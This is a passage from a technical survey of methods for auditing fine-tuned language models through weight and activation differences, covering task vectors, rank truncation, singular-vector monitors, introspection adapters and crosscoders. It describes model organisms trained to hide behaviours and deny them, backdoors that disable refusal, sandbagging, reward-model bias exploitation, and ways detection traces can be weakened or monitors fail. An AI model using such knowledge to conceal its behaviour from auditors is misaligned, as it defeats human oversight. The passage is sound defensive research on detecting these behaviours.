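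They measured departures from this condition by adding a second task vector and counting how many predictions changed on the first vector's task. Few changed close to the pre-trained weights, but many did once both vectors had multipliers above 1, which is a reason to distrust heavily exaggerated models. The condition seems to come from pre-training. Randomly initialised versions of the smallest model could learn the tasks one at a time, reaching 48.5% on average, but adding their task vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as no training.

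The behaviours that worry auditors often don't meet the condition. The financial-advice model's answers changed on unrelated prompts too, so its task vector changes more than its financial advice. In AuditBench, training a model to have a behaviour and training it to deny the behaviour both affect its answers to questions about itself, so an auditor may not be able to remove the denial and leave the rest alone.

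### Borrowing a change from another model

Without the earlier model, an auditor can't compute τ, although they can sometimes estimate the missing weights from several LoRA fine-tunes of the same model. They could also subtract a task vector τ′, taken from a related pair of models, from the fine-tuned model. If τ and τ′ have cosine ρ, subtracting the best multiple of τ′ removes a fraction ρ² of the squared distance to the earlier weights, or a quarter when ρ is 0.5. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, so a vector from an unrelated fine-tune would remove almost nothing.

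The two pairs also need to share a starting point. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) copied task vectors between image models with the same architecture but different pre-training. Average accuracy on one of the two tasks they added barely changed, from 56.73% to 56.71%. When the vectors came from the same model, the same operation raised accuracy from 58.7% to 78.5%.

Park and Cho's own method therefore transfers the effect of fine-tuning rather than the weights. It works on models that, like CLIP, turn an image and a piece of text into vectors and compare them:

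1. Choose N images from a task and M short texts that name its categories.
2. Measure the cosine between every image and every text, before and after fine-tuning the source model. The changes form an N-by-M matrix U, which has the same shape for every model.
3. In the target model, find a matrix A such that replacing each image vector f with f + Af changes the cosines by approximately U.
4. Multiply A by a fixed strength and build it into the target's last layer.

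The matrices U had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 between two models fine-tuned on the same task, compared with 0.23 between two different tasks on one model. In 3,360 trials, Park and Cho used matrices from two other models to add two tasks to a target model. Accuracy rose from 61.0% to 79.1% on one task and from 61.0% to 72.6% on the other. Matrices measured on the target itself raised accuracy to 83.6% and 76.7%, so the matrices from other models achieved 80% and 74% of that gain. Random matrices of the same size cut accuracy roughly in half.

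Reversing the sign of U cut the targets' accuracy on a task they had never been fine-tuned on from 61.0% to 25.8%. It also lowered their ImageNet accuracy by 6.7 points. An auditor needs a slightly different operation, one that returns a fine-tuned target to its state before fine-tuning.

The method also does not work on ordinary language models, because it needs two kinds of input to compare. A version for text might record how fine-tuning changes the log-probabilities of fixed answers to fixed prompts, but this is untested. For now, the main lesson for auditors is that fine-tuning on the same data can have similar effects on two models whose weight changes look unrelated.

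An auditor can also make a vector for a suspected behaviour. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, extract a writing style from the difference between models trained on contrasting styles, then add it to a base model at a chosen strength. If both models started from θ, the starting point cancels:

(θ + τ₊) − (θ + τ₋) = τ₊ − τ₋.

An auditor could apply this without the earlier checkpoint by training one copy of the fine-tuned model to flatter users more and another to flatter them less, then subtracting the difference between the two copies' weights from the fine-tuned model's. But the auditor's training data would determine the direction of the change and the auditor would choose its strength, so the result wouldn't show how much the earlier model flattered users.

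### Comparing a weight change with known ones

Task vectors can also serve as reference points. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, start from a trusted earlier model and fine-tune copies of it on harmful compliance, on refusals, or on ordinary useful tasks. They average the weight changes of each type. Let μ_C be the average for harmful compliance and μ_N the midpoint of the averages for refusals and useful tasks. Given an unknown fine-tune of the same model, their method, TRACE, finds the non-negative coefficients that best fit

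τ ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N,

and reports the score s = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N).

They tested the score on 760 models trained on mixtures with 0 to 100% harmful examples. In each of four model families, the ranking by score almost matched the ranking by share of harmful examples, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992. To check that the score wasn't just detecting harmful prompts in the training data, they trained pairs of models on identical prompts, one to comply and the other to refuse. The score rose only for the models trained to comply.

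TRACE never runs the unknown model, so the model's answers can't mislead the auditor. But it needs the earlier weights, and it only looks for the kinds of training that the auditor included among the references. The same harmful share gives different scores in different model families, so the score isn't an estimate of that share.

### Singular values and stable rank

A task vector contains one matrix ΔW for each weight matrix that fine-tuning changed. The singular value decomposition (SVD) that Spectral DeTuning relies on splits each of these into simple parts:

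ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The u vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, as are the v vectors. The singular values σ are positive and in descending order. For an input h, the change in the matrix's output is

ΔW h = Σ_i σ_i (v_i · h) u_i.

Each part measures how much of the input lies along v_i, multiplies that amount by σ_i, and writes the result in the direction u_i.

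The number of non-zero singular values is the rank of the matrix. Rank is a poor guide to how concentrated a change is, because it counts a tiny part the same as a dominant one. Stable rank weights the parts by their squared size:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁².

A matrix with singular values 10, 3 and 1 has rank 3, but its stable rank is (100 + 9 + 1)/100 = 1.10, so it behaves almost like a rank-1 matrix. If all three singular values were 10, its stable rank would be 3.

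The largest part's share of the squared size is one divided by the stable rank. In the example, that share is 1/1.10, or 91%. With a stable rank of 2, it would be half.

### Rank truncation

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces a way to audit a model by keeping only the largest part of each weight change. In the experiments on the AuditBench organisms, the procedure was:

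1. Compute ΔW for every matrix that fine-tuning changed. For a LoRA model, this is the adapter's correction.
2. Replace each ΔW with σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ and add it to the earlier model's weights.
3. Put 15 prompts to the resulting model that invite it to admit to unusual habits.
4. Give the 15 answers to an investigator, here GPT-5, which lists ten behaviours that the model might have.
5. Count a success if another model judges that any of the ten matches the real behaviour.

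The idea came from the adapters' matrices, most of which had stable ranks between 1 and 2. The researchers guessed that the largest component of each matrix holds the hidden behaviour and that the smaller ones hold the later training not to confess. If so, removing the smaller components would leave a model that still has the behaviour but no longer conceals it.

When asked to confess to a quirk, the model organism that praises everything Anthropic researchers do replied that it sometimes hedges too much. The truncated model replied that it might be too agreeable towards people with certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this by posing as an AI researcher.

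The investigator succeeded on 85–98% of the organisms trained on synthetic documents but only 18–38% of those trained on demonstrations. It did well on obvious behaviours, such as deferring to users or building an emotional bond with them, and worse on those that appear only in a particular context.

The guess about what each part holds could explain the gap between the two groups. The weight changes are more concentrated in the document-trained organisms, so the behaviour and the concealment might be easier to separate there. The researchers acknowledge they haven't verified this and have no strong theoretical reason to expect training to store two behaviours in separate singular components.

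They also suggest a simpler explanation, that many of the demonstration-trained organisms rarely confessed even before they were trained not to. Before that training, the document-trained organisms admitted their behaviour 59% of the time and the demonstration-trained ones 10.5%. The documents describe the behaviour in words, which probably makes it easier for a model to report. Even a perfect truncation would only restore the model to its state before the training against confession.

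Anyone with AuditBench's two separate adapters could test this guess by measuring how closely σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, the largest part, matches each one. Another test is to remove that part and keep the others. If the guess is right, the resulting model should lose the behaviour.

Two further controls would make the success rates easier to interpret. Truncation shrinks the weight change as well as lowering its rank, so an auditor should compare the truncated change with the full change scaled down to the same size. The scaling factor is 0.95 for a stable rank of 1.10, which would probably have little effect, but 0.71 for a stable rank of 2. The auditor should also run the investigator on the original model, because an investigator with ten guesses might list flattery or deference for any chatbot and so get some organisms right by luck.

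Rank 1 is also a poor choice for a model with many hidden behaviours. The researchers tried truncation on a model trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models (the models that score answers during training), such as a preference for numbers with a decimal point. This model's weight changes have much higher stable ranks than those in AuditBench.

| Parts kept in each matrix | Biases identified, out of 52 | Investigator suspects reward models |
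|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 3 | Yes |

The investigator still had only ten guesses, so it could have identified at most ten biases. This was one brief experiment, but it suggests trying several ranks. Keeping no parts of the weight difference gives the earlier model and keeping all of them gives the fine-tuned model, so the auditor can look for behaviour that appears at ranks in between.

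It's unclear how well truncation works beyond LoRA, because the largest part of a full fine-tune's weight change may hold much less of the behaviour.

### Using singular vectors as monitors

The same decomposition can help find the prompts that set off a trained behaviour. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) monitor directions from the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, one in the attention block and one in the feed-forward block. For each matrix, they take the 20 u vectors with the largest singular values, which are the directions in which fine-tuning changed the output most.

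While the model runs, the monitor computes the cosine between each token's activation and each of these directions. It records the highest and lowest values so far for each direction. If a new input produces a value outside the range for any direction, the monitor flags the input and widens that range.

False alarms become rarer as the monitor sees more inputs. If ordinary inputs all come from the same distribution, the nth has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so after 256,000 inputs the rate is at most about 1%.

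Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on models with backdoors that switch off refusal when a trigger appears, using nine combinations of training method and trigger type. In eight of them, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations, with false alarm rates below 1%. In the other, it flagged 67%. They think the rate was lower because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in ordinary traffic. Results were much better with different words.

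They also tried the monitor on three models that developers had trained to forget something. It flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of harmful conversations in another, but only 36% of conversations about hazardous biology and cybersecurity in the third, whose developers used RMU.

Removing the part of the activation that lies along the flagged directions can also recover forgotten material. This projection requires no examples of that material, because the directions come from the weights. In the RMU model, it restored 77% of the original performance on hazardous biology questions and 39% on cybersecurity, by Zhong and Raghunathan's measure. It was less effective on the Harry Potter model, which they suggest had changed more deeply.

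To audit ordinary chat models, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised the ten conversations with the highest cosine similarity to it and the ten with the lowest. The summaries mentioned emoji for 2.3% of the directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, a far higher share than in the other two models. The researchers then gave each model 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

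The method missed some subjects. OLMo's fine-tuning data are public, and between 1.7% and 3.7% of the sampled examples concerned politics, yet none of the summaries mentioned it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that these examples may not have changed the model's behaviour. The examples may instead have changed it through directions too weak to be among the top 20.

The bigger limitation is that the monitor can only react to inputs it receives. It can catch the first use of a backdoor after release, but a clean audit doesn't rule one out.

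Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the method without the earlier checkpoint, by decomposing the fine-tuned weights themselves. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. An auditor without the earlier checkpoint could not tell whether detection would work on their model.

Bao and colleagues adapted the singular-vector representation to identify harmful fine-tunes and found it weak. Its AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random harmful model above a random harmless one, was 0.57 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. TRACE scored 0.91 to 1.00. The monitor was designed to detect unusual inputs rather than harmful models, and the fine-tunes had left the matrices it normally uses unchanged, so these results don't show how well it works as designed.

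### Training a model to describe its own weight change

*Weight Oracles* (2026) uses a separate language model to read the weights, while *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) uses one to read a one-page summary of the weight change. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the fine-tuned model to describe its own weight change.

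Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts with many fine-tuned versions M_1, …, M_n of one model M. Each has a known change, described by an answer y_i to a question q_i such as "What topic were you trained on?" They then train one LoRA adapter A to minimise

(1/n) Σ_i −log P(y_i | q_i; M_i with A added).

Every M_i gets the same adapter and, in the experiments, the same question, so the adapter can only do well by making each model's answer depend on that model's own weight change. The auditor then adds the adapter to a new fine-tune of M and asks the question.

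For the first experiment, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 fine-tuned models, each trained to bring up a particular topic only when the prompt began with a secret three-digit code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on the other 100, without giving it the codes. A judge model rated how closely each answer matched the real topic, from 1 to 5.

| Model and method | Hidden topics | News headlines |
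|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Qwen3-4B, no adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Gemma3-4B, adapter trained on topics | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Gemma3-4B, adapter trained on headlines | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| Gemma3-4B, no adapter | 1.12 | 1.00 |

The second column shows scores for fine-tunes that had each learned 100 news stories about one event, where the task was to give the headline. Each adapter was very good at describing the kind of change it had been trained on and almost useless at describing the other. This is a serious weakness because an auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of change to expect.

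The adapter was more flexible within one kind of change. It still scored at least 4.58 when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger. It also worked on LoRA changes of higher rank than those it was trained on and on full fine-tunes of Gemma3-4B, though it worked less well on full fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B.

Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to report the trigger, a three-digit code, instead of the topic, but it got none of the 100 test cases right in any of five models. They suggest that naming the code is harder because the model has to work backwards from whatever mechanism recognises it, whereas to name the topic it only has to activate a behaviour it already has. They compare this to finding a password from its hash, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

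Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, addressed the poor transfer with a larger model and more varied training. Their fine-tunes had backdoors, odd habits, harmful roles and other behaviours. A second stage of training made the adapter favour accurate reports over invented ones. On AuditBench, an investigator using the adapter identified 59% of the hidden behaviours, compared with 53% for the next best tool. On a version of the model with 52 reward-model biases, the adapter brought out 16 of them in answers to 100 questions, while the unmodified model reported two. The adapter never reported that the model was trying to please a reward model, though the investigator had begun to suspect this from the rank-3 truncation.

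The adapter also produces false positives. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to models without the behaviours it had trained on, it tended to report them anyway, especially in the original model. In another test, it reported some form of deliberate underperformance in 33% of answers from two models that were hiding their abilities, and in 16% of answers from AuditBench models that weren't. An auditor can use such a report as a hypothesis to test, but it isn't evidence on its own.

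The reports can also include behaviour that the fine-tuning did not introduce. Shenoy and colleagues took two AuditBench organisms as starting models and trained a new adapter on fine-tunes of each. The adapter reported the organism's original behaviour in 8–10% of answers, although that behaviour predated the new fine-tuning. An auditor who wants to know what a particular stage installed would have to check the report against the earlier model.

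All these adapters learned from deliberately trained behaviours. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues studied accidental changes instead. They collected 213 LoRA fine-tunes from Hugging Face and measured how each had changed the model's willingness to answer harmful requests in 13 categories. They trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither. Their own design processes the outputs of the original weights and the fine-tuning adapter separately, so that the difference fine-tuning made is easier to use.

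On new fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B, this design was right 72.6% of the time for categories it had trained on, compared with 64.6% for always giving the most common answer from the training data and 66.4% for a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. When the categories were also new, the adapter scored 56.3% and the most common answer 48.4%. With Gemma3-12B, the corresponding figures were 51.9% and 51.0%, so the adapter was hardly better than a guess that ignored the model.

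## Reading the activation difference

The same weight change affects a model differently on every prompt. An auditor with both checkpoints can measure this effect directly as the activation difference, δ. The average of δ over many prompts worked poorly for undoing a chat model's refusals, but even an average that misses much of the change may clearly indicate the subject of the fine-tuning.

### The Activation Difference Lens

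*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduces a method for reading this average, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). It needs no fine-tuning data and no guess about the behaviour. The procedure is:

1. Take 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and run both models on the first five tokens of each.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the earlier model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and average over the passages. Doing this separately for each position gives five vectors, δ̄_1 to δ̄_5.
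3. Translate each vector into tokens with two tools, the Logit Lens and Patchscope.
4. Add a multiple of a vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated prompts, and read what it writes.

The Logit Lens treats a vector from the middle of the model as if it had come out of the last layer. It rescales the difference and multiplies it by W_U, the matrix that normally produces the logits and has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

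token scores = W_U · norm(δ̄_j).

Tokens whose rows point most nearly in the same direction as δ̄_j score highest. In most current models, reversing the vector reverses the ranking. The top of the list therefore suggests what fine-tuning added, and the bottom might contain words it suppressed, although ADL uses only the top.

This shortcut ignores the later layers, which may transform the direction before it reaches the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) corrects for this with a Jacobian lens, a matrix J that records how a small change at one layer affects the final activation, averaged over ordinary text. Decoding Jδ̄ instead of δ̄ made ADL better at naming some hidden behaviours but not others.

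Patchscope interprets the activation difference by running it through the model's later layers. The auditor gives the model a prompt that repeats words in a fixed pattern, such as "cat → cat, blue → blue, ?", and replaces the activation at the question mark with λδ̄_j. The model tends to continue the pattern with a word for whatever the inserted vector represents. The output depends on the strength λ, which is set using a second model.

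Patchscope worked better than the Logit Lens. A grader model that had been told what the fine-tuning was about rated between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens as relevant to it at the most informative position. For a model that had learned a strong preference for cats, these tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For one trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

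Steering exaggerates the change from fine-tuning instead of undoing it. The researchers gave the steered models 20 harmless requests, including one for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They used the largest multiple of the vector that kept the answers coherent. The cat model produced "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving", and the finance model wrote about tripling the risk. In general, steered answers resembled the fine-tuning data much more closely than unsteered ones did.

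### What an agent could work out

The researchers gave such clues to an AI agent based on GPT-5 to find out whether they were enough to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. They used 33 organisms built from seven models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Another six were "taboo" models, which give hints about a secret word but avoid saying it. The last was the cat model, which had trained only on sequences of numbers.

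The agent saw the token lists and the answers with and without steering. It could then send a few prompts to both models before describing what the fine-tuning was for. A black-box agent got only the unsteered answers to the same 20 requests, but could send up to 50 prompts. A grader model scored each description from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Prompts it could send | Score of at least 2 | Score of at least 4 |
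|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent could score 2 with only a partial answer. For a model with false beliefs about baking, a 2 meant that the agent had named the subject. For a misaligned model, it meant that the agent had named the subject or noticed that the advice was bad, but not both. So the 91% measures how often the agent learned where to look from ADL, and the 30% is a better guide to how often it learned what the training had done. "Stocks" and "options" would also be near the top of the list for a financial assistant that gave responsible advice.

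The black-box agent did well on the taboo models, whose responses readily reveal that they are playing a guessing game. ADL's advantage is greatest when a model's responses offer no such clues and the auditor doesn't know what to ask.

### Why ordinary text carries a trace

Oddly, a model trained on false facts about cakes shows signs of that training even when it processes the start of an unrelated web page. The researchers attribute this to overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by treating every text as if it were about baking, and nothing in the training penalises it for doing so on other subjects.

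The project-and-replace test along δ̄ supports this. Restoring the earlier model's values in that direction removed an assumption that helps predict the fine-tuning documents but hurts prediction of ordinary text. All three models then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well, while the Qwen and Llama models improved on ordinary text. Gemma 3 1B got slightly worse on ordinary text, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect. On the fine-tuning documents, even Gemma's loss rose much more than it did with those controls.

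ADL therefore detects what the training examples had in common, which may not be the behaviour that worries the auditor. Examples that share a subject can leave a strong trace even if they teach nothing harmful, while a harmful behaviour learned from varied examples can leave a weak one. Mixing ordinary text into the training data also weakens the trace.

The activation difference is also smaller on ordinary text than on text related to the fine-tuning. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations of 80 taboo models, relative to the typical spread between ordinary prompts in the original model. The median shift was 0.09 to 0.18 on ordinary prompts, depending on the original model, and 0.26 to 0.72 on prompts about the guessing game.

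A developer can further reduce the trace on ordinary text by penalising departures from the earlier model on ordinary prompts during training. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that ADL can fail on models trained this way. The second version of the financial-advice model was trained with such a penalty, so ADL might find little in it.

### Training a model to put activations into words

A list of tokens can identify a subject but can't easily convey that a model gives reckless advice about it. Some researchers have therefore trained language models to describe activations in sentences.

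Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of the original model to answer questions about its activations. The question contains placeholder tokens, and after an early layer the method adds an activation v to each placeholder's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

This makes every added vector as long as the activation it joins, so that vectors from different sources are on the same scale.

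The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, answering yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether its sentiment was positive), and predicting the words just before or after the tokens whose activations it received. All the activations came from the original model. Training took 10 GPU hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one, and the same oracle then works on any fine-tune that stays close enough to the original.

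Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on activation differences, which were not in its training data. They fine-tuned two models on each of three kinds of bad advice, gave the oracle the differences, and asked "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An agent read the replies and guessed what the fine-tuning was for. It scored about 2 out of 5, the same as with ADL. The oracle was easier to use because ADL needed around 100 trial answers per model to tune the steering strength. Both methods may have been limited by the models themselves, since half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary conversation and most of the models were misaligned only on the subject of the bad advice.

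A natural-language autoencoder consists of a verbaliser, which turns an activation into a short paragraph, and a reconstructor, which turns the paragraph back into an activation. It learns without questions or labelled answers. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original, so the verbaliser has to put enough information into its paragraph for the reconstructor to recover the activation.

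A verbaliser learns only from whole activations, so a difference between two activations is an unusual input. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first checked that it could handle vector arithmetic. They combined activations for analogies, such as king − man + woman. The expected fourth word appeared in 80–87% of the verbaliser's descriptions, and the subtracted word almost never appeared.

They then compared the methods on three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on bad advice. The black-box agent could send five prompts to both models, and the others could send none. Each score is the average of five gradings on the same 1-to-5 scale.

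| Fine-tuning data | ADL | Activation Oracle | Autoencoder | Black-box agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The ranking of the first three methods is uncertain with only three organisms, and the best method varies from row to row. The autoencoder seems weak partly because of how its descriptions are worded. They usually open with the format of the text, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mention finance only in passing. The agent then mistook the recurring formats for the main finding.

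Further training on differences can help. Blasi Núñez and colleagues rewarded the verbaliser for naming the secret words of six taboo models, then tested it on seven others. The share of descriptions containing the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% with Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% with Gemma 3 12B.

The Logit Lens, the oracle and the autoencoder all discard the length of the vector. They therefore scale a near-zero difference up to normal size, and the oracle will usually describe it anyway. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracle often guesses wrongly and isn't trained to express doubt. Before reading any translation, an auditor should compare the size of the difference with a baseline, such as the difference a harmless fine-tune produces.

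### Applying a translator to the fine-tuned model alone

A verbaliser can also describe the fine-tuned model's activations without subtracting the earlier model's. This doesn't require access to the earlier model if someone has already trained a verbaliser on it. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried this on 12 taboo models, made by training four chat models to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". They used the original chat models' verbalisers unchanged. The descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions, depending on the model.

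The standard objection to results like this is text inversion. Activations partly encode the text that the model has just read, so a translator might reconstruct the prompt and add plausible guesses. Its output would then seem to reveal what the model knows but would be based only on what the auditor typed.

Torrielli and colleagues' test guards against this. The prompts asked for the secret but contained none of the three words, and all three versions of each chat model received identical text. At those positions, the descriptions contained the model's own word 12–25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. A translator that only rewrote the prompt would have produced the same words for all three versions, so the information must have come from the activations.

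The comparison between versions is necessary because verbalisers tend to produce certain words whichever model they describe. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran a similar check on activation differences, "book" and to a lesser extent "song" appeared in the descriptions of every taboo model. The high success rates for the models that really were hiding those words are therefore weak evidence that the verbaliser detected them. An auditor who has only one suspicious model can run the verbaliser on the original model with the same prompts and ignore whatever appears for both.

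Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether the oracle was only recovering the text of the prompt (text inversion). They fine-tuned models on the tastes and origins of 100 fictional people, then gave each model a prompt containing only a name and asked the oracle about facts such as that person's favourite food. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models (compared with 5% for an untrained oracle) and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. This is evidence that the oracle can read facts from a model's activations that aren't in the prompt. But the fine-tuned models answered open-ended questions correctly over 80% of the time when asked directly, so asking works better than translating activations if the model isn't hiding anything.

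A description can depend on the right activation and still be wrong about it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that reconstruction rewards a description for identifying an activation, whether or not the description is true. A false statement works just as well as a true one if the reconstructor has learned which activation it goes with. The test with identical prompts doesn't rule this out for the rest of a description, so an auditor should treat each claim in it as a lead to test on the model's behaviour.

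An autoencoder made for the original model can also fail on a heavily changed one. The autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reconstructed activations from light fine-tunes about as well as those from the original model, or better. It failed on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trained on over 5.5 trillion more tokens, mostly code. An auditor can measure the reconstruction error on any model using only the activations and the autoencoder, and stop if the error is too high.

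Reading every position takes a lot of compute because the verbaliser writes about 130 tokens for each. Torrielli and colleagues trained a simple ranker to pick positions based on the layout of the conversation. On the taboo models, reading the 5% of positions it ranked highest achieved 96% of the success rate of reading them all, compared with 59% for a random choice. Success meant that at least one description was about the secret.

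Some of the most useful positions to read come before the user's message. A token's activation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the difference at the system prompt and the opening chat markers is the same for every user prompt. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recovered secret words most often from the chat markers before the user's message in three of the four chat models they tested. Similarly, when Loos and Eberle exchanged KV caches, they found that a few tokens in the system prompt and template carried much of the fine-tuned behaviour. An auditor can read these positions without having the suspect model generate any text.

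### Crosscoders

Averages and translations give an overall impression of a change. A dictionary divides the change into parts and shows which texts activate each one. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once, with the same feature strengths but separate directions:

h_earlier ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j^earlier + b_earlier

h_ft ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j^ft + b_ft.

Here f_j measures how strongly feature j is present in the text, and the two vectors d_j show how each model represents it. If only the fine-tuned model has the feature, d_j^earlier should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore sort features by comparing the lengths of the two vectors:

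Δ_j = ½ [1 + (‖d_j^ft‖ − ‖d_j^earlier‖) / max(‖d_j^ft‖, ‖d_j^earlier‖)].

A value near 1 marks a feature as specific to the fine-tuned model, a value near 0 as specific to the earlier model, and a value around 0.5 as shared.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this sorting can be badly wrong. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with a crosscoder of the original design, and 3,176 features appeared to exist only in the chat model. Most of these turned out to be present in the base model too. The cause was the penalty that keeps the number of active features small,

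μ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j^earlier‖ + ‖d_j^ft‖),

known as an L1 penalty. It creates false chat-only features in two ways.

*Complete shrinkage* happens when a concept is weaker in the base model. Suppose a feature has f = 1, and its true strength a is 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model. The crosscoder sets the length b of each vector to minimise (a − b)² + μb, which gives b = a − μ/2, or zero if that is negative. With μ = 0.6, the chat vector gets a length of 0.7 and the base vector gets zero. The feature looks exclusive to the chat model, even though the base model has it at a quarter of the strength.

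*Latent decoupling* (a latent is another name for a feature) can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models. The penalty is μf(1 + 1) if the crosscoder represents the concept with one shared feature whose two vectors have length 1, and the same amount, μf + μf, if it uses one base-only feature and one chat-only feature. The reconstruction is equally good either way, so training doesn't favour the shared version. If the crosscoder splits the concept, an auditor would see one concept that chat training seems to have created and another that it seems to have deleted, even though nothing has changed.

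To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take a supposed chat-only feature and find the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations:

β_m = the value of β that minimises Σ_i ‖β f_j(x_i) d_j^chat − h_m(x_i)‖².

The ratio ν = β_base / β_chat is near 0 for a truly chat-specific feature and near 1 for one that both models share equally. In the shrinkage example it would be 0.25. The same calculation is then applied separately to the part of the base activation that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. A shrunken feature shows up in the missed part, and a decoupled one shows up in the reconstruction, because other features reconstruct its contribution there.

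To fix this, they replace the L1 penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of n inputs, the crosscoder keeps only the nk strongest feature activations and sets the others to zero. Without the L1 penalty, weak vectors are no longer pushed towards zero length, and splitting a concept in two uses up two of the nk places instead of one. Most of the chat-only features found this way were genuine.

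Many of the chat-only features are easy to interpret. One responds when the user states something false, and another to questions about the model's own experiences. There are separate features for refusing harmful instructions and for responding to stereotypes, and an average over refusals would merge them. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens.

Minder and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour by adding them to the base model's activations and running the chat model's later layers on the result. They measured how much this reduced the KL divergence from the real chat model. Over nine tokens near the start of the answer, the more chat-specific half of the selected features reduced the divergence by 50%, and the other half reduced it by 6%. All the crosscoder's features together reduced it by 78% over those tokens, but by only 59% over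 full answers. Over full answers, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the part it captured. An auditor who reads every feature in such a dictionary may therefore miss much of what changed.

A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that the fine-tuned model now uses in new situations. An auditor therefore cannot use it to tell whether fine-tuning created a behaviour or brought out one the model already had.

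### Dictionaries built for the difference

A crosscoder spends most of its capacity on what the two models share, because shared features help it to reconstruct both. The obvious alternative is to train a sparse autoencoder on the difference alone:

δ ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j + b.

On the same pair of Gemma models, this kind of dictionary closed 88% of the KL gap between base and chat behaviour, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. It also found features that inhibit a behaviour. In a hybrid of the two models, 42% of replies to a greeting continued with "or concerns", and adding one feature from the dictionary reduced this to 2%. Inhibitory features could help an auditor find what fine-tuning suppressed, but they are easy to overlook because the texts that activate them don't contain the suppressed behaviour.

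The drawback is that a difference doesn't show the starting value. If a concept's strength rises from 0 to 1 in one place and from 5 to 6 in another, δ is the same. The auditor has to check the earlier model's activations to find out whether the concept was already there.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine the two approaches for narrow fine-tunes, in which the changes are often too small for an ordinary crosscoder to spend features on. They reserve 20% of the features for what the models share and add a term to the training loss:

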